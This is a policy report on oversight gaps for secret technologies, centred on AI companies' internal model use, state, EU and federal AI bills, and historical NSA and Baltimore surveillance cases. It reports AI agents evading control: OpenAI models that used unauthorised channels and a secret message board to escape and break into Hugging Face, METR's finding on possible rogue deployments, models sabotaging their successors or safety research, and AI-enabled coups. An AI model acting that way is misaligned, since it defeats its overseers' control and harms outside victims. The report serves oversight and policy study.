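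Anthropic's refusal acted as a fire alarm. Through it, the public learned of a disagreement over two possible uses of AI before anyone had shown that either was happening. The public had learned of the phone records programme only years after it started. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, concluded in his half of the essay with Horowitz that neither the laboratory nor the executive branch should settle the limits alone, and that Congress should write them into law. Such a law would answer both the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies and Anthropic's complaint about gaps in the law, but legislators would have to agree on definitions, which no one else has managed so far.

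### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that two kinds of opacity reinforce each other. Even an AI system's makers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. When an intelligence agency uses that system in secret, outsiders cannot examine the answer, the data behind it or the decision that followed.

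Suppose a program scores phone users by how closely their behaviour resembles that of known militants. An analyst sees the score and adds it to other evidence. A commander reads the analyst's assessment, and a congressional committee later receives a short notice of a strike. Each of them may act honestly without being able to tell whether the score was based on a meeting with a bomb-maker or a habit that thousands of innocent people share.

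This kind of opacity is older than AI, as the NSA's trouble with its phone records shows. Human judgement can also be hard to inspect, and a computer can at least record what it did, as supporters of Maven point out about its data tags. But a log of the data a model received and the output it produced may not explain why it produced that output, and overseers need permission to read the log.

Deeks's most concrete proposal is a law modelled on the one for covert action. Congress would define the riskiest uses of AI, senior officials would have to approve them, and the committees would receive notice. Such a law would probably have helped with Maven, but Pentagon officials who described the project as video analysis, not targeting, might have decided that the law did not apply. The military's cyber notices have the same weakness because they depend on the Pentagon's own risk ratings.

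Notifying overseers would also do little if they could not interpret what they were told. Deeks wants them to have more technical expertise, and her case is supported by the fact that congressional staff had trouble judging the CIA's drone videos. For AI, overseers would need people who could design a test, run it on the agency's system and compare the results with the agency's claims. The panel of scientists that advises Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a modest model for this.

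She also hopes that government lawyers and policy officials will impose limits from inside. They did so in March 2004, when the threat of resignations forced President Bush to change Stellar Wind. But such limits last only as long as the people in charge support them. NSM-25's framework was a serious attempt at internal restraint, but a new president cancelled it after nineteen months.

Deeks also sees technology companies and foreign allies as possible checks, because they sometimes know things the public does not. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how little a company can do once the government has other suppliers. Allies are harder to replace. A country that shares intelligence with the United States can ask how the United States will use it in its software and withhold some if the answers are poor, but those conversations are also secret.

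## Who checks what AI companies do with models they have not released?

California requires the largest AI developers to report regularly on the risks of models they use internally, but officials receive only summaries and have no independent way to check them. The most thorough outside review so far was voluntary, and each of the four companies that took part could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing. In July 2026, a model OpenAI had never released played the largest part in a break-in at another company. The victim announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

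### How internal use differs from public use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses "internal deployment" for a working AI system that only its developer's own staff can use. Such a system often has fewer safeguards than a public one. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that tries to comply with any request. Companies have good reasons to relax safeguards internally, since they know who their employees are and cannot measure how well a model writes attack code if it refuses to write any.

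Internal models also have more permissions than customers' chatbots, which cannot change the company's own software. An internal model may read private code, edit experimental code, start training runs and assign work to other models. Staff with the right access can rewrite its standing instructions, so a careless or malicious employee could give it a harmful goal.

An internal system has no customers or outside researchers to notice its faults, even when it affects the public. Elon Musk said in 2025 that xAI's model Grok would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show people. Users would see the results but not how the company had set up the model.

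Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Their definition includes models the public can also use, if the developer relies on them for sensitive work such as training new models or maintaining its infrastructure. This is sensible, because the same model can do far more damage with an employee's permissions than with a customer's.

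### How long companies have models to themselves

In early 2026 the best models inside the leading companies were about two months ahead of anything the public could use, according to *Under the Radar*, an analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials. The institute does not explain how it reached this figure, but individual cases are roughly consistent with it. Anthropic's staff had a head start of at least six weeks with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it in December 2024. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, Retraction Watch reported. Mathematicians could check the proofs but could not test what else the model could do.

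Part of the delay is useful, since engineers spend it training the model to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. But the company can also use the model in the meantime. Anthropic reported that its staff each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of it. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but it shows how much of a company's work now involves its models.

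### A faulty model that helps to build the next one

A company may use one model to write its successor's training code, produce the successor's training examples and test the result. If the first model has a hidden fault, or an attacker has tampered with it, it could add a weakness to the code or bad examples to the data. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could also manipulate the safety research meant to catch such problems. Staff who reviewed only some of its work might miss the change, and the successor would then help build the next model. Tests before a public release might reveal odd behaviour but not its source.

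The best evidence on whether a model could do this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

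That July, agents inside OpenAI escaped the company's control for a time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the company was testing several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An internal research model, similar in scale to the public GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models used a malicious dataset to get in, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

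No model corrupted its successor in METR's findings or in the break-in, so that part of the argument is still a prediction. The break-in does support the claim that internal models can act against their developers' wishes and cause damage before anyone stops them. It became public in an unusual way, because it had an outside victim with its own reasons to investigate. There would be no such victim if a model quietly altered training data.

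### A few people with exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group seize power. People who want to take over a country have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of these can refuse. If AI could do their work, their refusal would matter much less. A few executives who alone controlled the best models, or who had secretly trained them to be loyal, might gain an advantage nobody else could match.

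This would require a model good enough to replace many skilled people, a long lead over everyone else's models and very narrow access. A two-month lead is probably too short for most of the feared harms. Access has also been broad. The America First Policy Institute says employees typically get unrestricted use of the strongest internal models, and that thousands may know of a new model before the government does. With so many users, someone is likely to notice if executives use a model improperly.

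But broad access makes theft and misuse by individual employees easier, which is the institute's main worry. It bases much of that worry on the number of foreign nationals at AI companies, which is weak evidence about any particular employee. The risk is still real, and a company that takes it seriously will let fewer people use its best models. Better security could therefore concentrate control. A company could reduce that second risk by telling a regulator roughly how many people have access and how senior they are, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

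### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal evaluation act. They found that companies could argue that each set failed to cover some internal uses.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a product goes into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act covers internal use, and describes the research exemption as the most complicated objection. Kwon and Casper rely heavily on this analysis and add that using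 a model to speed up commercial development should not count as scientific research.

Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide to the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI), starts from the opposite position. It says the Act generally does not cover a model used only internally, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects people's rights. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some use in internal processes. The two sides would mainly disagree about whether a model that builds a company's next product is "essential" to providing it. A company could also argue that a model running only in the United States has never entered service in the EU.

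The two American state laws mention internal use explicitly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could run a model for weeks on a few important tasks and claim that this was not extensive use.

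Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department their code, training data and models on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines "deploy" as giving access to anyone outside the company. A developer that kept a model in-house could therefore refuse the request without violating the ban.

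Exempting tests can have a similar effect. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. The bill would require companies to report a loss of control over a model only if it happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in started during a test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the event its sponsors cited to support it.

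### Assessments fixed at one date

Safety laws usually assume that a company finishes a product, has someone assess it and then sells it, but internal models may never be finished. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January. Throughout February, staff retrain it daily and connect it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the company need not have disclosed anything if it classified each change as minor.

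The voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to dealing with this. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate risky models throughout development and to update their reports when, for example, a model gets more computing power or new tools. But a company has to act only when it has reasonable grounds to believe the changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument, and it makes that judgement itself.

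California and New York combine company-defined triggers with fixed deadlines. A large developer sends the state a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, though California's law lets it propose another reasonable schedule. It also reviews its safety framework once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days. A fixed deadline is harder to evade than a trigger the company defines, but companies have typically kept their best models to themselves for two months, so a model could go from first internal use to public release between two quarterly reports.

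### Regulators who lack information

A regulator needs to know what a model can do before it can tell whether a law covers the model, but it may have no power to ask until it has shown that the law applies. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people.

New York partly solves the problem by requiring large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. The state then knows which companies to question, but not which models they have. In the EU, companies must submit detailed reports on a model's abilities when they place the model on the market. For a model that a company keeps internal, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

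| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When internal use counts | Disputed | "Extensive" use, undefined | "Extensive" use, undefined; only models with a link to New York |
| Regular reports on internal risks | No fixed interval; updates after material changes | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
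| Protection for whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the Act |
| Register of developers | No | No | Yes |

California's law also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and to send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports a concern. This partly makes up for what the state cannot see, but it covers only staff whose jobs involve safety risks, so an engineer in another department who found a problem would have less protection.

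The state laws have spread since January 2026, but their central weakness remains. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's. It defends California's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. A year after California's law passed, however, the report was still advising the state on which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommended that the state build its capacity to evaluate models. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the quarterly summaries. They know the subject well but have an interest in the approach succeeding.

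Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, just after the Hugging Face break-in. The following month, Andrš (2026) used the break-in to argue in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. But penalties deter companies only if someone can detect violations, and Kwon and Casper think employees may often be the only reliable source of information about them.

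### Models that Executive Order 14409 can miss

The government's 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 count back from a planned release date, and a model that a company intends to keep for its own researchers has no such date.

The order also lets developers and officials determine together whether a model "under development" crosses the hacking threshold. The America First Policy Institute points out that this could cover internal models, but the order does not specify whether officials could test them or at what stage. The government's unpublished framework might clarify this.

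The export controls of June 2026 had a similar weakness. They named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a leaked copy of the letter. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and faced no controls. Foreign employees could therefore have lost access to Mythos 5 while still using a better model. Officials also know little about companies that have never released a model, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by a former OpenAI scientist.

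The institute proposes three remedies. Officials could interpret the existing voluntary framework as covering any model that beats the company's previous best. The president could make companies hand such models over. Or companies could report, perhaps monthly, on how their internal models score in tests, how much computing power they use and what security weaknesses they have.

Handing over the models would give the government the most information, but it would also create another oversight gap. The institute wants agencies including the NSA to have these models for defence, and the NSA already uses the models it tests. Handing them over would give the NSA even earlier access, under rules the public cannot read. Regular reports would give officials less information but would not give an intelligence agency a new tool. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for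 the Brennan Center, a civil liberties organisation, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases, which would include uses by the agencies as well as the companies.

### What companies could disclose

The laws require reports on internal use but leave their contents largely to the companies. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four groups:

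- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Use:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training new models an expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to get a model past its own monitors.
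- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what happens after an incident.

One proposal is a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, would instead require a company to report each time it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model, and to explain why this is safe. This catches important changes sooner but depends on how the company interprets "substantially", so using both rules would be safer than using either alone.

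In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the federal government impose a similar duty. According to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026), the proposal would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

Companies have serious reasons to object to requirements that they test and report on unreleased models. Reporting a sudden rise in the computing power devoted to an internal model could reveal a new project to competitors, who might then speed up their own. Describing the monitoring system could help a thief or a misbehaving model avoid it. Regular testing takes staff and computing power. Companies that must publish the problems they find may also look less hard for them.

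Charnock and colleagues answer most of these objections by proposing that the public get a summary, sometimes after a delay, while a regulator or trusted evaluator gets the details over a secure channel. Banks and drug companies already share secrets with regulators this way. This works well for trade secrets but less well for embarrassing facts, because a company may fear the regulator's reaction more than the public's.

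It also does not establish whether a report is true. A company's published claims could count against it only if someone later finds out what really happened, so the paper is too optimistic in arguing that this risk leaves companies little incentive to mislead. A report can also be wrong without anyone lying, as the NSA's accounts of its phone records system showed.

### Voluntary reviews

METR's review went further than any of the laws require. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning those models wrote while working. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR did not need their approval to publish its overall conclusions.

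METR was open about the limits of its review. Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would then not have disclosed that it had taken part. Companies could remove private details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission mattered to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR also needs good relations with the companies to get access. Its findings are still credible, because a reviewer trying to please the companies would be very unlikely to conclude that their AI use could plausibly lead to rogue deployments.

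An investigation after an accident can have similar limits. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face break-in. Their 91-page analysis explained how the agents coordinated on a secret message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the reviewers could look only at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates, which covered much of the important activity but prevented the reviewers from following the evidence into earlier tests or assessing how the company responded afterwards.

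Companies also publish their own risk reports. Anthropic released a redacted one in August 2026. The following month, Dario Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this and has since started.

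Outsiders working inside a company can find problems that its reports miss. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Staff testing can be much quicker. Before most employees could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether it behaved as intended.

An internal audit department could check the company more regularly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who would report directly to the board, as internal auditors at banks do. They could examine the models, the security around them, or how managers make decisions about them. Tests of the models are the most direct but go out of date fastest. With a major release about every 110 days, a yearly audit could miss two or three models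 entirely.

Such auditors would resemble inspectors general, but they would have no legislature to report to. Their board would want the company to succeed, and the public might never see what they found. Gomez and colleagues found that outside reviews had so far mostly left out the risks of companies using models internally before release, so even a private audit would be an improvement.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

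Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) linked the three to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had shared.

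The researchers gave a different account, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

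Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company needs such rules if it is to let outsiders in. Outsiders cannot judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the researchers shared. Whichever side is right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

California's whistleblower protections might not have helped. They protect staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They do not list outside evaluators such as METR, which may understand a technical warning better than a prosecutor would. Letting staff speak to an approved evaluator, under an agreement that protects trade secrets, would close that gap.

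### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei announced several further steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a first small step. Anthropic also delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

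The wait gives testers two weeks, rather than the 24 hours Mythos Preview got, to find faults in a model before it influences its successors. But the restriction covers only one kind of work, so Anthropic's staff could still use the model for other tasks, including safety research, where a faulty model might also do harm. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research the restriction covers, and no regulator checks that it keeps its promise.

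Critics thought the wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagined AI systems improving themselves over six more generations, with 14-day waits that would total only twelve weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the direction but wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. These criticisms matter most to people who want to slow the whole industry down. A two-week inspection that catches a fault can be worthwhile even if it barely slows progress.

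Anthropic has tied its pause on general releases to better misuse filters. The pause keeps powerful hacking tools away from criminals for longer, but it also extends the period when only the company and its approved partners can use the model. During that time, the public, independent researchers and most of Anthropic's customers cannot test it. The longer the pause lasts, the more oversight depends on evaluators whom Anthropic has chosen to let in.

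## Which proposed rules would have shortened the gap?

A duty to report a capability at first use would have shortened the gap most across three known cases: Baltimore's phone trackers, the NSA's phone records and OpenAI's internal models. Requiring approval before public release, as one of the new AI bills would, would probably have changed nothing in any of them. Inspectors with access to the systems would have helped most in the NSA and OpenAI cases, where the people in charge did not fully understand what they were running.

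The first two cases have well-established dates. Baltimore's police had been tracking phones for seven years when, in November 2014, a court learned how. Four legislators heard about the NSA's phone records programme in October 2001, but the surveillance court set no rules for it until May 2006 and imposed no penalty until March 2009. The third case is the unreleased research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. When outsiders learned of its part in July 2026, California's law already covered "extensive" internal use. No regulator is known to have penalised OpenAI.

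### The bills in December 2026

None of the three main AI bills was law in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment" and require models to meet government standards. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI research. The sponsors also promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose an immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs,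 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would evaluate the models, whereas the SAFE AI Act gives that work to the government.

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The Democrat Lori Trahan was among its cosponsors, of whom Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five. This version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on the same subjects. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

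Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to start again. That may not take long, since *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the first FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help three proposals led mostly by Democrats, but the proposals will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

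### When the duty begins

Release is a convenient trigger because everyone can see it, but Baltimore's police and the NSA never released anything, and OpenAI never released its research model. The MONITOR Act might even lengthen the period when only the developer has a model, because a company that must wait for approval to release it can keep using it internally.

The Federal Communications Commission reviewed phone trackers for approval before sale, but it checked them as radio equipment, and nobody asked it to consider what police would tell judges.

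A trigger based on capability starts earlier. The July FRONTIER bill used computing power as a rough substitute for capability. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company would become a "frontier developer" when it began training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large developers would have to publish how they decide on internal use and report catastrophic risks arising from it. A fixed number is hard to dispute but goes out of date, because better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing power. Officials could raise the threshold, but the summary does not mention lowering it.

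Measuring capability directly avoids that problem, but someone has to do it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to track how well AI systems can research and build their successors.

First use is the simplest trigger for tools that nobody trains or sells in public. The local surveillance laws already work this way, and under a similar law in Baltimore, elected officials would have learned about the trackers in 2007. The law would also have delayed the trackers' use by some months and might have created a backlog like San Diego's. If the president had obeyed it, a first-use duty would have ensured that the full intelligence committees and the surveillance court learned of the NSA's program in October 2001. But President Bush might well not have obeyed it, since the 1978 Act already required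 a court order for much of Stellar Wind and he bypassed it.

For AI, a coalition asked Senate leaders in September for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). If OpenAI had been required to report its research model at first internal use, officials would have known that the model existed, but not that it would escape. First use is hard to define for a model that engineers retrain every day.

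### Inspectors inside the organisation

Evaluators inside OpenAI could have learned about the escape while it was happening or soon afterwards. It is much less clear that they would have prevented it, because they might have noticed the weak isolation beforehand or might have approved it. The models broke out during a test of their hacking ability, and the SAFE AI Act would require more such tests.

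The July FRONTIER bill relied on incident reports and outside verifiers. Its list of reportable incidents included "loss of control", apparently without an exception for tests, so it would probably have covered the break-in. The largest developers would also have had to retain a licensed verifier who could access unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. However, the bill set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company might not have reached it. The bill also excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the NSA's use of a model would largely fall outside it.

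Independent inspection could have shortened the gap in the phone records programme. A technician who compared the court's order with the NSA's software could have found the alert list at a first annual audit in 2007, instead of in January 2009. But an inspector inside the agency is not enough. The NSA's inspector general did not learn about Stellar Wind until August 2002, ten months after it began, because the White House controlled who could know about it.

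Hashim and colleagues argue that the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, companies would not have had to meet most of the requirements until June 2028. At the recent pace, a company could release four or five major models before then.

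The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A deadline like this can take effect within weeks, but a later administration can drop it as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's framework.

### Permissions that expire

If a programme has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a vote to continue it, so its opponents don't need to win one to stop it. The phone records programme is a good test of this idea because it had expiry dates throughout, first under the president and then under the surveillance court. Most renewals changed nothing, since the same people read the same arguments from the same agency.

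Two deadlines did matter. In March 2004 James Comey could refuse to certify part of Stellar Wind because a renewal was due, and in June 2015 the approaching expiration of Section 215 forced Congress to decide whether to renew it. Both times, the decision-makers had new information, from Justice Department lawyers in 2004 and from Snowden's disclosures in 2015. A renewal vote by uninformed legislators can be worse than no vote, because the government later treated the 2010 and 2011 extensions as Congress's approval.

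An expiry rule would have done little in Baltimore, where detectives could get a new order for each phone. It looks more useful for AI, because a company could not keep relying on an old assessment if its permission to use a model internally lapsed every 90 days or after major retraining.

Under the July FRONTIER bill, a provisional emergency order against a model would last 45 days and a final one 90, and officials would need a fresh finding to renew it. They would have to give their reasons and, if the developer asked, defend the order at a hearing. The export directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explained very little, so Anthropic would have had more to contest under the bill.

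### Fixed dates for publication

American wiretap law has had a kind of publication rule since 1968. A judge must normally have the people named in a criminal wiretap order notified within 90 days after the tap ends, but can postpone the notice for good reason. Because the tap is already over, the notice doesn't help suspects evade it, but it does let them challenge it. If the same rule had applied to phone trackers and required a plain description of the method, people in Baltimore could have begun asking questions in 2007 or 2008.

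The FBI's secrecy agreements could also have had a publication deadline. The earliest agreement in CEHRP's collection dates from July 2011. If it had been published after one year, defence lawyers could have read its terms more than two years before the Baltimore hearing.

An agency cannot usefully notify everyone in the country, so bulk collection calls for publishing the legal rule. If the surveillance court had been required to explain its May 2006 order and publish the explanation within a year, the public would have had confirmation of the collection in 2007 rather than 2013. The duty to write an opinion matters as much as the deadline, because the court wrote none for seven years. Some terrorists might have changed how they used phones, but the loss would probably have been small, because the oversight board found that the records had achieved little.

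Publication would add less in OpenAI's case, since California already makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. It would help more with the government's review of new models under Executive Order 14409. Officials could publish the rules on who may use a model under review, and for what, while keeping the hacking tests classified.

### Protected channels for staff

William Binney, a senior technical expert at the NSA, left in October 2001. He and former colleagues warned Diane Roark, who had clearance and oversaw the NSA for the House intelligence committee, that the agency was collecting Americans' data. Roark raised the matter with the committee's leadership and the NSA's director in 2002, but the collection continued. In 2007, FBI agents investigating a newspaper leak searched her home and those of Binney and two of his colleagues. None of the four faced charges.

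Protection from retaliation would have spared them that, but it would not have made the committee's leaders act. A reporting channel works better if it reaches several overseers, at least one of whom did not approve the programme. Officers in Baltimore might not have used one, because they thought prosecutors and judges had approved what they were doing.

AI companies may be more promising. Their safety staff include people who look for problems and want outsiders to know about them. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers concerned contact with an evaluator. A legal right to brief a cleared evaluator could have revealed the break-in a few days sooner. That right might matter much more for a fault with no outside victim.

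### The proposals compared

Verdicts marked "inferred" are based on reasoning about the case, because nobody has tried the rule in comparable circumstances. The AI bills do not cover police forces or agencies, so the verdicts on these bills in the first two columns assume that each bill's design is extended to those bodies.

| Proposal | Phone trackers in Baltimore | US bulk phone records | OpenAI's internal model | Main cost |
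|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty at first use or at a capability threshold | Knowledge moves from 2014 to 2007, and a rule could follow. City laws elsewhere support this. | Inferred: full committees learn in 2001, if the president obeys. | Inferred: officials know of the model before July 2026. No earlier penalty. | Delay; disputes over what is new |
| Government evaluators inside (SAFE AI) | Inferred: earlier knowledge, but only if inspectors may speak to judges. | Inferred: penalty moves from 2009 to about 2007. | Inferred: knowledge within hours or days. Prevention uncertain. | Skilled staff; access to secrets |
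| Approval before release (MONITOR) | No date moves. A federal regulator had approved the equipment. | Inferred: no date moves, as the NSA released nothing. | Inferred: no date moves. | Slower public access |
| Published policies and private verifiers (FRONTIER) | Inferred: knowledge by about 2008. | Inferred: a first audit finds the alert list in 2007. | Inferred: a prompt incident report, a few days sooner. | Verifiers depend on clients |
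| Permissions that expire | Inferred: no date moves. Police get new orders. | Mixed: most renewals changed nothing, but those of 2004 and 2015 did. | Inferred: a penalty becomes easier, since officials can refuse renewal. | Paperwork; routine approval |
| Fixed publication dates | Inferred: knowledge by 2008 with notice to suspects, or 2012 with published agreements. | Inferred: public confirmation moves from 2013 to 2007. | Inferred: little change. | Targets adapt |
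| Protected channels to cleared overseers | Inferred: little change. | Little change. A warning in 2002 had no effect. | Inferred: knowledge a few days sooner. | Leaks; unfounded complaints |

The proposals in the first two rows work well together. Overseers can use a report made at first use to decide where to look, and an inspector can check whether the report is true. Few of the proposals would lead to earlier penalties, and penalties still depend on someone being willing to impose them.

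### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once built a much stronger check on a secret technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the country's nuclear work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party.

The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This duty was continuous, so members did not have to guess what to ask or wait for an operation that triggered a notice. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required other agencies to supply any atomic energy information the committee requested. The committee could hire its own scientists and other experts.

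The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had power over legislation, which joint committees normally lack. It handled atomic energy bills from both chambers, so the members who heard the secrets also wrote the law. By the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission needed the committee's authorisation for its entire budget.

In 1956 the commission allowed a group of utilities to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. Its own panel of safety experts had advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there, and the commission kept that advice from the public. The joint committee found out, and in 1957, little more than a year after the panel's warning, Congress passed a law that made the panel's reports public and required hearings on reactor licences.

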